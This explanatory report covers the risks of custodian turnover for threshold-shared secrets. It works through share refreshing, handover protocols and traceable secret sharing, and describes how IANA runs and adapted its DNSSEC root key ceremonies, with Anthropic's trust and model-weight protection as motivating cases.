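Only one founding trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust remains, the chair Neil Buddy Shah. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical forum post, quotes the company's explanation of the first two departures. Anthropic (2026) announced the next two, and Kahn (2026) reported the last in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

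Five trustees left in a little over three years. Because the body often had empty seats, that is a departure rate of roughly 40% a year per serving trustee. With so few people, chance could easily have halved or doubled that rate, and trustees serve one-year terms, so some turnover is part of the design. The slow replacements are more worrying. After Christiano left, the trust had only three of its five members until Anthropic announced a new trustee in June 2025, about 14 months later. During that time, a body that required three votes could not have acted without every remaining member. Because trustees elect their own successors, a shortage could also make it harder to appoint more. In October 2026, one seat was still vacant.

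### A key lost within one election

The cryptologists' election of November 2025 shows that a 3-of-3 rule can fail even when custodians serve only briefly. Moti Yung was still in his post when he lost his key, so a count of departures like IANA's would not have included the failure. Heise reported that the mistake wasted a month of voting for seven positions.

Benaloh and colleagues had warned the year before that the method used in Helios, the association's voting system, is more fragile than having a single key. They also gave a simple remedy. Three trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then hold all three keys between them, which turns the 3-of-3 rule into 2-of-3.

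The association moved to a 2-of-3 rule and announced a key-handling procedure that every trustee must follow. Yung resigned as a trustee. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key during an election, the old rule, which allowed no spare keys, fails about 3% of the time, while the new rule, which allows one, fails about 0.03% of the time.

That improvement depends on the election being short. If three custodians had to protect a key for five years at the 10% loss rate, a 2-of-3 rule would have a 34% chance of lockout. One spare is enough for a month, because two losses in that time are very unlikely, but not for a period in which the group should expect to lose at least one person.

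A commenter on Schneier's blog suggested a 3-of-5 rule instead, which would have kept the old protection against two trustees colluding. It would have failed less often than 2-of-3, about once in 100,000 elections under the same assumption, but would have required recruiting and training two more trustees.

### When one cause removes everyone

The model multiplies probabilities, which assumes that departures are independent, but people often leave for the same reason or because someone else has left. After John Jumper moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him, according to Nolan. In August, the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to start a company, and on the same afternoon DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, announced that he would give up day-to-day control. A panel that included both the chief scientist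 and the chief executive would have had to replace two members at once.

Departures can have a common cause even when nobody coordinates them. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's safety staff had not coordinated their exits but were "sort of individually giving up". He blamed the company's shift toward products and his colleagues' fading influence. If he was right, many people were reacting separately to the same change, and the most committed custodians might all have left in the same year.

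Custodians can also share a dependence they do not know about. Multichain let people use cryptocurrency from one blockchain on another. It held the original coins as collateral, and several servers were supposed to control them jointly through multi-party computation, a family of methods that includes threshold signing. The Fantom Foundation, a customer, later said Multichain's terms had described these servers as "incapable of one-person control".

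On May 21, 2023, Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, Zhaojun, from his home. The rest of the team contacted the server operators, who no longer had access. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in. These details come from Multichain's own statement, which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reproduced. The police also took his computers, phones and hardware wallets, according to The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China*, and the usual signers could not fix the service's problems.

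The team said it kept the service running for a while with login details stored on Zhaojun's home computer, which his sister let them use. On July 6 and 7, an unknown party moved about $130 million out of Multichain. The sister then moved another $107 million into wallets she controlled, which the team said was to protect the money. Police detained her on July 13, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, and the project shut down.

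Multichain therefore suffered both a lockout and a takeover within two months because Zhaojun's account controlled all the servers. The operators needed that account to do anything, and whoever controlled it could apparently act alone. Multichain had only one independent custodian, regardless of the number of servers. The threshold mathematics may still have worked perfectly, since it includes no check on who rents the machines.

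No court has tested these facts. Fantom sued in Singapore and won by default because Multichain did not take part. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (High Court of Singapore, 2024), the judge awarded about $2.2 million but stressed that the facts were mainly Fantom's assertions and that he was making no finding on the merits of its allegations about the defendants' involvement. The best evidence for one-man control is Multichain's own admission, which embarrassed a company that had advertised the opposite. But the admission also blamed a man in custody who could not easily reply. It is still unclear who made the July 6–7 transfers.

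A small change to the model shows how much a shared cause matters. Let L be the chance of lockout from separate departures, and suppose that an event which removes everyone happens at a yearly rate c. The group avoids lockout only if it escapes both, so

chance of lockout = 1 − e^(−ct) × (1 − L)

At the root key's average rate, L for a 3-of-7 group over five years is about 1%. Adding a shared disaster with a rate of 2% a year raises L to about 10%. For a 3-of-3 group at the 10% rate, the same disaster raises L only from 78% to 80%. Estimates that leave out shared causes are therefore most misleading for the groups that seem safest when departures are treated as independent.

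Adding custodians barely reduces the risk of lockout. Doubling the 3-of-7 group to 3-of-14 makes lockout from separate departures almost impossible, but the total risk is still 9.5% because the shared event removes everyone. Keeping the original seven custodians and cutting the rate of that event from 2% to 0.5% a year lowers the total to about 3.5%. At Multichain, cutting that rate would have meant putting the servers under accounts that different people owned and paid for.

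## How is a departed custodian's share cancelled?

A share is a number that people can combine with other shares without a machine's approval, so a company can't cancel it the way it cancels a badge or an approver's account. A machine checks badges and accounts against a current list every time, so they stop working once the company deletes the entry, even if the holder keeps the badge. A custodian who copies a share from a smart card to a laptop can return the card and keep the share. Taking back the card cancels the share only if the card could never release it.

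Passing the share to a successor does not cancel it either. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, custodian 3 holds the number 5. If that custodian retires and gives the 5 to a replacement, two people have it, and either can combine it with custodian 1's share to recover the secret, 7. Four people now hold usable shares, although the records list only three custodians.

The group can change the secret or refresh the shares. Changing the secret might mean encrypting the model weights under a new key and dividing that key among the current custodians. This also protects against someone who has already learned the old key, but some secrets, such as a certificate authority's signing key, are hard to change because many other people and systems depend on them. Refreshing the shares replaces every share but keeps the secret the same.

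### Refreshing the shares

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how custodians can refresh their shares themselves, without a dealer and without reassembling the secret.

The method adds a random line that has height zero at x = 0. The secret is the original line's height at x = 0, so it stays the same, while the heights at the custodians' positions change. The line in the example was 7 + 3x, modulo 11. If the group adds 4x, the new line is 7 + 7x.

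| Custodian | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 (the successor) | 5 | 12, which becomes 1 | 6 |

Custodians 1 and 2 now hold shares of 3 and 10, so the line through them has a slope of 7 and the secret is 3 − 7 = −4, or 7 modulo 11, as before. The retired custodian still has the old share of 5. Combined with custodian 1's new share, it gives a line from 3 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 3, with a slope of 1 and an incorrect secret of 2. Combined with custodian 2's new share, it gives 9, which is also wrong. These results don't help the retired custodian guess the secret, because they depend on the slope of the added line, which the retired custodian does not know.

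Anyone who knows the added line can update an old share, so no single person should choose it. The custodians build it together:

1. Each custodian picks a random slope. Suppose they pick 1, 9 and 5, which add up to 15, or 4 modulo 11.
2. Each custodian calculates the height of their own line at everyone's position and privately sends each person the relevant number. The first line has heights 1, 2 and 3, the second 9, 7 and 5, and the third 5, 10 and 4.
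3. Each custodian adds up the three numbers for their position and adds the total to their old share. Custodian 1 has 1 + 9 + 5 = 15, or 4, so 10 becomes 3.
4. Everyone erases their old share and all the numbers they used in the refresh.

A dishonest custodian could ruin the secret by using a line that does not pass through zero. To prevent this, Herzberg and colleagues have each custodian publish the result of raising a fixed public number to the power of their slope in modular arithmetic. The others can use this result to check the numbers they receive, but cannot feasibly work out the slope from it. If a number fails the check, its recipient accuses the sender, who must reveal the number and prove that it is the one they sent. The group then leaves out the contribution of whoever cheated.

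Their proof assumes that an attacker controls fewer than half of the custodians at any time and that enough honest ones remain to form a quorum. For a group of seven, it therefore covers quorums of up to four. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) addresses groups in which most custodians may be dishonest.

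### An attacker who moves between custodians

Herzberg and colleagues were mainly worried about break-ins, but the same method works for departures. An attacker might copy one custodian's share in January, lose access, and copy another's in June. These copies accumulate, just as leavers' shares do, unless the shares are refreshed. The attacker must then collect a full quorum between two refreshes. For a secret that has to last five years, a weekly refresh cuts the time the attacker has to do this from five years to one week.

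In the departure model, a 3-of-7 group with a 10% yearly departure rate had a 57% chance that leavers alone could form a quorum within five years. If the group fills its vacancies and refreshes every share once a year, that chance falls to about 11%. With a monthly refresh it is about 0.1%, and with a weekly one about 0.006%. These figures also assume that everyone who stays erases their old shares.

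Weekly refreshes are easy for servers but a burden for people who keep their shares in safes. A group of people could instead refresh its shares after every departure, so that no two former custodians hold shares from the same set.

The group also has to replace the keys that protect its messages. Custodians encrypt the refresh numbers they send each other. If the retired custodian can still decrypt messages meant for position 3, they can see that 1 was added there and update their old share from 5 to a valid 6. Herzberg and colleagues therefore have every custodian choose a new communication key before each refresh and sign it with the old one. A thief with the old key could announce a false replacement, but the real custodian would announce one too, and the conflict would reveal the theft.

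### Erasing the old shares

Old shares still work together after a refresh. The old 10 and the old 5 lie on the old line, so together they still give 7. If custodian 1 secretly keeps the 10, the retired custodian needs only that one accomplice to recover the 7.

Old shares become useless once fewer than a quorum of them exist. A 3-of-7 group must therefore destroy at least five of its seven old shares. If two people leave with copies, all five who remain have to erase theirs, because one forgotten backup combined with the two departed copies would be enough to recover the secret. A 5-of-7 group needs to destroy only three, so a higher quorum makes erasure easier, but it also makes lockout more likely.

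The numbers added in the refresh matter for the same reason. In the 2-of-3 example, a custodian who remembers the number added to their own share can work out the whole added line, because a line through zero has only one unknown, and can then update the leaver's old share of 5. With a quorum of k, the added curve has k − 1 unknowns, so this would take k − 1 custodians.

Nobody can prove that they have erased a number, since they could always have made another copy, so even recent designs still assume erasure. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) lists it among the conditions for its security proof, alongside the difficulty of the underlying mathematical problems. People have spent years trying to break those problems, but a group has little more than its custodians' word that they erased their shares. Hardware that creates shares internally and never exports them would provide better evidence.

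### Replacing a share that has gone missing

If a custodian dies or leaves without handing over their share, the successor has no share to refresh. Custodians 1 and 2 could send the successor their own shares, but the successor would then know the whole secret.

Herzberg and colleagues solve this with another random line, which has height zero at the missing share's position instead of at x = 0. If custodian 3's share is lost and custodians 1 and 2 hold their original shares of 10 and 2, those two jointly create the line 5(x − 3). Its heights at x = 1 and x = 2 are −10 and −5, which are 1 and 6 modulo 11. Custodian 1 sends the successor 10 + 1 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11, and custodian 2 sends 2 + 6 = 8.

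The successor draws the line through these two points, which has a slope of 8. Its height at x = 3 is 8 + 8 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11, so the missing share is 5. Its height at x = 0 is 3, which reveals nothing about the real secret. The group repairs the share just before a refresh, which changes it from 5 to 6, so any copy of the lost share stops working with the current ones.

The repair needs a full quorum of surviving shares, so it could not have rescued the cryptologists' 3-of-3 election.

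### Handing the secret to a different group

Over several years, a group may want to change its size or its quorum as well as its members. Sharma and Srivastava explain how an old quorum can redivide the same secret among a new group. Suppose the 2-of-3 group, whose refreshed shares are 3, 10 and 6, wants to hand over to a 3-of-5 group.

Custodians 1 and 2 could find the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second: 2 × 3 − 10 = −4, or 7. Custodian 1's part of this sum is 6, and custodian 2's part is −10, or 1. Neither tells the other their part. Each hides it at x = 0 on a curve of their own, using a parabola because the new quorum is three:

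- custodian 1 picks 6 + 8x + 5x²
- custodian 2 picks 1 + 4x + 7x²

Custodians 1 and 2 each send every new member the height of their curve at that member's position. The first new member gets 6 + 8 + 5 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11, from custodian 1 and 1 + 4 + 7 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, from custodian 2. Adding these gives a share of 9. The five new shares, 9, 2, 8, 5 and 4, all lie on the parabola 7 + x + x², so any three of them can be used to recover the secret, 7. Nobody had to assemble the secret during the handover. The old custodians must then erase their shares, or two of them could still use the key under the old rule.

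Simply passing shares from leavers to their successors is much weaker, as Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) shows with a 3-of-5 group. Two members leave, and each gives their share to a replacement. An attacker who never controls more than two members at a time corrupts one of the leavers and one member who stays, and later corrupts both replacements. One replacement holds a share the attacker already has, but the other holds a new one, which gives the attacker the three shares needed to recover the secret.

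Even with fresh shares, a handover is vulnerable because both groups are active at once. An attacker who controls two people in each group may have four working together. Herzberg and colleagues (1995) avoided this case by counting anyone the attacker controls during a refresh toward the limit both before and after it. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) assumes the attacker can control up to the limit in each group, and cites an attack that breaks the 1995 refresh under those conditions.

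Their answer is to raise the quorum during the handover. They hide the secret at one point of a surface instead of on a line. A slice of the surface in one direction is a full share, and in a 3-of-5 group any three full shares reveal the secret. A slice in the other direction is a reduced share, and it takes five of those. The handover has four steps:

1. The old members send points from their full shares to the new members, who use them to build reduced shares. Four corrupt people still cannot recover the secret from these.
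2. The new members refresh the reduced shares by adding a random surface with height zero at the secret's position.
3. They exchange points again to build new full shares, which restores the quorum of three.
4. The old members delete their full shares, and the new members delete their reduced ones.

This protection needs more people than ordinary use of the key. With a quorum of three, the system must tolerate two members sending false points, so at least five old members must be present to guarantee three correct ones. A group of five therefore loses that guarantee if anyone leaves before the handover. If up to a fifth of the members might leave between handovers, the group needs at least six.

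A handover takes little computing. In tests by Maram and colleagues, one among about 100 machines spread over several continents took less than five seconds and 2.3 megabytes of messages, while the best earlier method needed about 5.3 gigabytes. Those tests assumed that every machine followed the rules. When one does not, CHURP switches to a slower procedure that can identify and expel it. Yurek, Xiang and colleagues, in *Long Live The Honey Badger*, later criticised existing handover methods for handling faults badly and proposed one that tolerates them better. For a committee of seven people, finding enough honest members who are still willing to take part is likely to be harder than the computation.

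### Finding out who sold a share

Refreshing limits how long a stolen share is useful, but it does not discourage custodians from selling their shares. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine a buyer who advertises $100 for each share and promises sellers that nobody will be able to prove they sold. The buyer can keep this promise in ordinary secret sharing, because a seller can scramble a share to remove anything that identifies them, and a court could not rule out that the dealer, who knows every share, had faked the evidence.

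The 2021 scheme gives each custodian a share in two parts. The dealer does not know one part, so the dealer cannot frame an honest custodian. The other part contains a secret that the custodian does not know, which helps the dealer trace a leak. The shares are large, at very roughly 65,000 bits for a 256-bit secret.

Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, reduced the shares to twice the size of the secret and found a way to trace ordinary Shamir shares. They assume the sellers hide their shares inside a program that reveals the secret when the buyer adds enough further shares. An investigator who obtains the program can identify the sellers by feeding it made-up shares.

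The modulo-11 example shows why this works. Suppose custodian 3 hides the refreshed share, 6, in such a program. The investigator enters a false share of 0 at x = 1. The program draws the line through 0 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3, which has a slope of 3, and returns −3, or 8. The investigator then enters 1 at x = 1. The slope is now 8, and the program returns 1 − 8 = −7, or 4. Raising the input by 1 therefore changes the output by 4 − 8 = −4, or 7. If the program had contained custodian 2's share, the change would have been 2, whatever the share's value. The investigator can therefore work out the seller's position from the size of the change. In the full scheme, each custodian has a random position from an enormous range, so the position almost certainly identifies them.

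A successor should therefore receive a new position as well as a new share. Otherwise, the test might identify a position that two people have held, and each could blame the other.

Tracing is only a deterrent, and it works only if somebody gets hold of the program. It also fails if a full quorum sells together, because the members can rebuild the secret and sell that, and nothing in it identifies them. For systems that use shares to decrypt messages, *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem) presents special keys that can expose at least one member of a quorum that sells a decryption program. The members could avoid exposure by keeping the program and anonymously decrypting messages for a fee.

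Later research has weakened the case for relying on these schemes. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) found that sellers could easily build programs that defeat the guarantees of all the earlier work, and proposed stronger schemes. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) improved on these but proved an impossibility result for programs that remember earlier queries, which could detect testing and stop answering.

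Another approach is to make custodians distrust their accomplices. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) designed a form of secret sharing in which collusion produces evidence that a judge can check, putting custodians in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which one colluder can publish cryptographic proof against the others. Both would make a conspiracy riskier to join, especially for a former custodian who no longer knows whom to trust.

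### Signatures combined with a shared seal

Many systems count signatures from a list of approved signers instead of using shares, so removing a departed custodian means deleting one entry. But if a thief copies a signing key, the copy works until someone notices and replaces the key, and a thief with enough keys can approve anything.

Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, proposes requiring a shared seal as well as the signatures. The design is for companies that look after cryptocurrency, but it could apply wherever a machine checks permission before acting. It works as follows:

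1. In advance, the custodians jointly create two random secret numbers, a and b, for each future decision. Every custodian holds a share of both, and nobody knows either number.
2. When someone proposes an action, a standard formula turns its description into a number x. The seal for that action is ax + b.
3. Each custodian who approves calculates the same expression from their own shares, signs the result and sends it in.
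4. The machine checks the signatures. It also checks each custodian's numbers against a fingerprint that it stored during setup, and combines them to get the seal. If everything matches, it allows the action and never accepts those two secret numbers again.

When a custodian leaves, the group removes their signing key from the list and refreshes the shares for future decisions. A thief who has stolen enough signing keys but no shares cannot make a seal. Decisions still in progress are an exception, because custodians reveal their shares for a decision when they approve it. If enough custodians whose keys the thief holds have already approved one, the thief can reuse the shares they revealed to authorise something else. Porechna recommends freezing such decisions as soon as anyone discovers that a key has been stolen.

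The design is at an early stage. Porechna, of EternaX Labs, has published demonstration code and tested it with 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 groups. It is still an open question how to replace the stored fingerprints after a refresh without briefly interrupting approvals or accepting old and new shares side by side. Porechna also concedes that bribing a full quorum defeats the design, as it does every other threshold scheme.

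The seal gives permission but does not decrypt anything. To protect model weights with it, a company would need a secure device that held the whole decryption key and released it after checking the signatures and the seal. Anyone who broke into that device could bypass the custodians.

### What a refresh cannot undo

A refresh changes who can use a secret in future but does not undo past uses. Wang (2026), in *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths*, discusses this limit for a related system, in which several custodians must each supply a factor to open a digital asset. Destroying one factor blocks future openings if nobody kept a copy. But anyone who has already opened the asset has the underlying key, so the owner can shut them out only by moving the asset to a new key.

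The owner of a cryptocurrency account can make an old key worthless by moving the coins to an account with a new key. A company cannot do the same with model weights that someone has decrypted and copied, because neither refreshing the shares nor changing the key for its own files affects that copy. Even a stolen file that is still encrypted remains at risk, because the old key will always open it. Refreshing therefore has to begin before the first suspicious departure.

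A refresh also needs a quorum. If a 3-of-7 group waits until only two members have usable shares, those two cannot rebuild the missing shares or hand the secret to anyone else. With four members left, the group could still restore itself to seven, although a dishonest member would make this harder. The safest time to refresh is after the first departure, when the group has the most members to spare.

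Any three members of a 3-of-7 group can carry out a handover, so they can also take over by dividing the secret among a new group of their choice, without asking the other four. As with the signers on chips, a stricter rule for appointing custodians has to be separate, and something other than the shares has to enforce it.

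## How have internet keys outlasted their custodians?

Most of the 21 people who began guarding the internet's root key in 2010 have left, and the key still works. IANA keeps most custodians' credentials in a guarded room, so a departing custodian has almost nothing to copy. It does not refresh every share when someone leaves. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, use similar rooms and ceremonies. Browser makers can also stop accepting an authority's certificates, a threat that does not depend on its custodians.

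### What the root key signs

The domain name system (DNS) converts names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which let a computer detect a forged answer. The signatures form a chain that starts with the root key. This key signs a second set of keys, which belong to Verisign, the American company that maintains the list at the top of the system. Verisign uses them to sign that list, which has an entry for .com, .org and every other ending, and the operators of those endings vouch for the names below them. A computer that trusts the root key can therefore check signed names anywhere in the world. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a blog post from the registry that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes the ceremonies as crucial to running the DNS securely.

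IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows staff to use the root key (technically the "key signing key", or KSK) only to sign this set of keys or to prove that they have the root key. Each signature lasts at most 21 days, so IANA normally makes three months' worth at a time. If the signatures ran out, computers that check them would start to reject answers. The key does not encrypt web traffic, and many domains still do not use DNSSEC.

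### How a ceremony runs

IANA holds a ceremony about four times a year, alternating between Culpeper in Virginia and El Segundo in California. Each site has its own seven officers, who are volunteers from separate organisations. None may be affiliated with Verisign, IANA's parent organisation ICANN, or the ICANN affiliate that operates the key. Any three of a site's seven officers can activate the tamper-resistant device that contains the root key.

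The officers do not take their smart cards home. Each card stays in a deposit box inside a safe. The box has two locks, and the officer has the key to only one of them. APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) describes a routine ceremony:

1. A staff member opens the safe that contains the boxes. Each officer unlocks a box together with the ceremony leader, takes out a card in a sealed bag and compares the bag's serial number with the record from the previous ceremony.
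2. A different staff member opens a second safe. The leader takes out the signing device and a laptop that has no disk, no battery and no network connection.
3. Three officers hand over their cards, and the leader inserts them into the device one by one to activate it.
4. The leader loads Verisign's public keys, and the laptop displays their hash. A Verisign representative reads out the hash from the company's own papers, and everyone in the room checks that the two match.
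5. The device signs the keys. Staff put the equipment into new sealed bags and return it to the safes, and everyone signs the script to confirm that it is an accurate record.

An internal witness records the time of each step and any departure from the script. Cameras film the room from several angles, and IANA has streamed the ceremonies live since 2018. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) lets anyone download the script from before and after the event, recordings from three cameras and the computer logs.

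Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the PIN adds no secrecy. Safes, sealed bags and witnesses protect the cards instead.

Seven other volunteers keep recovery shares outside the two sites. Any five of them can rebuild the key that encrypts IANA's backup of the root key. IANA would need them only if all its signing devices failed. Five dishonest shareholders would still have to get the encrypted backup out of the equipment safe. Each shareholder must prove once a year that they still have their share. IANA should therefore discover a loss before an emergency, whereas the cryptologists' election organisers discovered theirs when they tried to count the votes.

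### Two failures in 2020

In February 2020, a faulty lock delayed the ceremony in California. The manufacturer was discontinuing the locks on both safes, so IANA had arranged to replace them that week. The first replacement went smoothly, but the old lock on the equipment safe accepted the code and did not release the door. The backup safe controller could not open it either. APNIC reports that a locksmith needed almost 20 hours to drill the safe open.

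The officers had travelled from around the world and generally planned to stay for only two days, the ceremony date and a spare. *Drilling for the KSK* (APNIC, 2020), written by one of them, explains that three could wait, exactly enough for a quorum. They completed the signing on the evening of Saturday, February 15. Because IANA signs well ahead, the existing signatures were still valid for about six weeks, so it could have called another quorum if the three had gone home.

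The pandemic made all the officers hard to reach at the same time. IANA had planned its next ceremony for April 23 in Virginia. In late March, Kim Davies, who runs IANA, set out three options on a mailing list for DNS operators: gather a quorum as planned, pick another date and use only officers based in the United States, or sign with staff alone, which he was already preparing to do.

The second option would have been difficult. IANA lists the United States as the country of only two of the 14 officers serving then, one short of a quorum, although others may have lived there. IANA had spread its officers around the world to reduce risk, and ICANN acknowledged that this now made a normal ceremony much harder. Damas (2020), one of the officers, wrote in *The Best Laid Plans…* that people had long worried about the United States closing its borders because of war or unrest, but nobody had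 thought of a virus. He considered a staff-only ceremony the most likely option, though also the least desirable.

ICANN's board approved the modified ceremony on April 16. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), the board had considered four options, including ending signing altogether, which it thought could cause widespread outages. Four officers, one more than the quorum, sent their box keys to California, where separate ICANN employees around Los Angeles kept them. Seven people carried out the ceremony in El Segundo. The officers joined by video call, gave staff permission to use their keys, and watched staff seal the keys in new bags for return.

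Staff made nine months of signatures instead of three so that nobody would have to attend another ceremony in 2020. The pandemic continued, and in December IANA's key manager announced that the board had approved a similar ceremony for the following February, again with seven local staff (Pavez 2020). IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 42* (2021) lists signatures for another nine months. Staff physically held the outsiders' keys for both ceremonies, which together covered a year and a half of signatures. *DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 43* (Steel 2021) reports that by October 2021 only a backup officer was sending a key by courier.

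### What the officers can prevent

Before the April ceremony, Myasoedov (2020) objected on the operators' mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system of outside representatives. In the week of the ceremony, ICANN argued publicly that the new arrangement kept all the necessary protections, because different employees looked after the keys, the officers took part remotely and anyone could watch. Davies had already told the list that the officers, auditors and suppliers broadly supported the plan.

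The next table shows what changed.

| Needed to use the root key | Usually held by | Held in April 2020 and February 2021 by |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the room and both safes | Staff | Staff |
| IANA's key to each deposit box | Staff | Staff |
| The officer's key to the box | Officer | Staff |

ICANN was right that the officers could still see what happened, but they could no longer stop it by withholding a key. If staff had departed from the script, an officer could have objected over the video link, but the objection would have worked only if someone in California chose to act on it.

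Even in ordinary times, the officers cannot completely block ICANN. If officers are unavailable, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells staff to find another date if time allows. If it doesn't, staff must film the event, get signed statements from those present and drill open any deposit box they have no key for. Davies wrote that ICANN had designed the facilities with staff-only ceremonies in mind. The procedure has no separate rule for officers who are available but refuse to take part.

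The signing device requires three cards, but ICANN can obtain them without three officers' consent. This makes a lockout very unlikely, but it also means the officers protect the key mainly as witnesses. To use the key secretly, several employees would have to collude, get past alarms and cameras, and replace drilled locks and numbered bags before the next ceremony. The officers and the public would then have to miss the signs of tampering. The system therefore protects strongly against a secret takeover by staff but weakly against an open takeover by ICANN itself.

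IANA's priorities are consistent with this design. Its *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* classifies the absence of officers or shareholders as a medium-level incident and the loss or compromise of the key as a high-level one.

Approving keys nine months ahead also gave a thief more time to use a stolen one. Olaf Kolkman, an officer at the time, explained in TechTarget's *COVID-19 strains critical certificate authority processes* that quarterly signing limits the exposure to about 90 days if somebody steals one of the keys that the root key has approved. IANA normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days in the future, but it added an exception to its policy on April 7, 2020, 16 days before it first used the exception. It didn't add rules for storing the extra signatures, or specify which managers must approve them, until November, when some were already in storage.

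IANA held back the extra signatures and released them at roughly the usual times. In August 2021, it gave Verisign the last set from that February's ceremony (Pavez, 2021, *SKR 2021-Q4 has been Transmitted to the RZ Maintainer*).

There is little sign of the loss of confidence that Myasoedov predicted. Volunteers kept applying, and IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, for the year to November 2025. Those audits covered both staff-only ceremonies. But an auditor checks mainly whether an organisation follows its own controls, and IANA had changed its rules beforehand to permit what it did. The clean audits are therefore better evidence that IANA did what it announced than that the emergency rules are strict enough. In ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report*, the auditor also gives the usual warning that compliance may deteriorate.

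IANA's openness probably did more to preserve trust. APNIC's *Cryptography, rituals and transparency* (2021) recommends that anyone who changes a ceremony document the change and show it. *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, from the Dutch DNS software maker NLnet Labs, advises other key operators to plan for a ceremony that a quorum of witnesses cannot attend.

### Replacing the officers

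To replace an officer, IANA brings the old and new officers into the safe room. The old officer opens the box and hands over the cards in their sealed bags. The new officer inspects the bags, puts them into a different box and takes its key. If the old officer cannot come, a locksmith drills the box open. Either way, a copy of the old key no longer gives access to the cards. A departing officer who was never alone with an unsealed card has also had little chance to copy it.

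The recovery shareholders are more exposed, since they keep their cards for years. APNIC reports that when one leaves, staff check that the cards still work, repackage them and give them to the successor. If the departing shareholder managed to copy the share, the copy still works. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* records that staff reissued the shareholders' cards in April 2024, without stating whether the new cards contained new shares.

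Replacements have often come late. One officer committed to five years and served fifteen. The ceremony schedule lists no replacements between October 2017 and May 2022, then 14 in the next three and a half years, so part of the rise in the departure rate after 2020 was probably a backlog. A normal handover needs both people in the same room, and IANA postponed inessential work during the pandemic.

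The death of Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who held one of the seven recovery shares, caused another delay. He died in April 2021, and his successor started in 2022, apparently at the May ceremony. For about a year, only six people could supply the five shares needed for recovery. Discontinued hardware also slowed the process, because moving the root key to new devices requires its own ceremonies and new credentials.

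The usual advice is to replace one custodian per ceremony, so that experienced people are present while a newcomer learns. IANA replaced two at once in May 2022, November 2022, April 2024 and February 2025. Catching up on replacements this quickly reduced the risk of losing several long-serving custodians before their successors were ready, but it also left the group less experienced.

In November 2025, ICANN announced eight new representatives (NicNames, *Strengthening Root DNSSEC*, 2025). One took over an officer's seat that month, and the other seven joined the reserve list, which grew from five people to 12. A reserve list makes it quicker to find a successor, but somebody still has to arrange the handover.

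ICANN chooses the representatives from volunteers, so it selects the people who observe it. The ban on affiliated candidates and the public list of names make it harder for ICANN to fill the seats with allies, but neither would stop it from preferring agreeable volunteers.

### Changing the key itself

Fourteen custodians left during the eight years in which IANA used the same root key. IANA could not change the key after each departure, because computers around the world store its public half and must receive the new public half before the switch.

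IANA generated a successor key in April 2023. The manufacturer then discontinued the signing devices, and IANA generated another key on a different model in April 2024. It published the new key in January 2025 and began signing with it on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, although it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. IANA is due to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, and plans to begin deleting its copies in April.

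Replacing the key will have taken three years, from creating the new one to starting to delete the old one. ICANN notes that this is only the second change ever made. The first was delayed by a year, from 2017 to 2018. IANA's policy estimates that a root key will be in use for five years, but the old one lasted eight. For most of that time, a thief who had copied the key could have kept using it for years unless IANA carried out an emergency change, which would have disrupted computers that did not yet have the replacement. Because the key takes so long to replace, IANA has to rely on the guarded room to keep it from being stolen.

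### Certificate authorities

A browser uses certificates to check that a website, such as a bank's, is genuine. Certificate authorities sign these certificates, and each authority protects its own root keys. The Baseline Requirements, the industry's common rules, require at least two trusted people whenever an authority stores, backs up or recovers a private key. An auditor must also witness the creation of a root key, in person or through a video recording.

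In practice, many certificate authorities use larger groups. TechTarget reported in 2020 that most key ceremonies involved auditors, notaries, lawyers and official witnesses as well as the authority's own staff. An authority may need fewer people for routine signing. The major browser makers required an outside audit every year.

One authority, GlobalSign, needed five or six trusted people to access its root keys. Its security chief, Arvid Vermote, said many of them were senior executives, himself included. The company had put active copies of its keys on three continents so that a disaster in one or two places would not stop it, but the pandemic reached all three.

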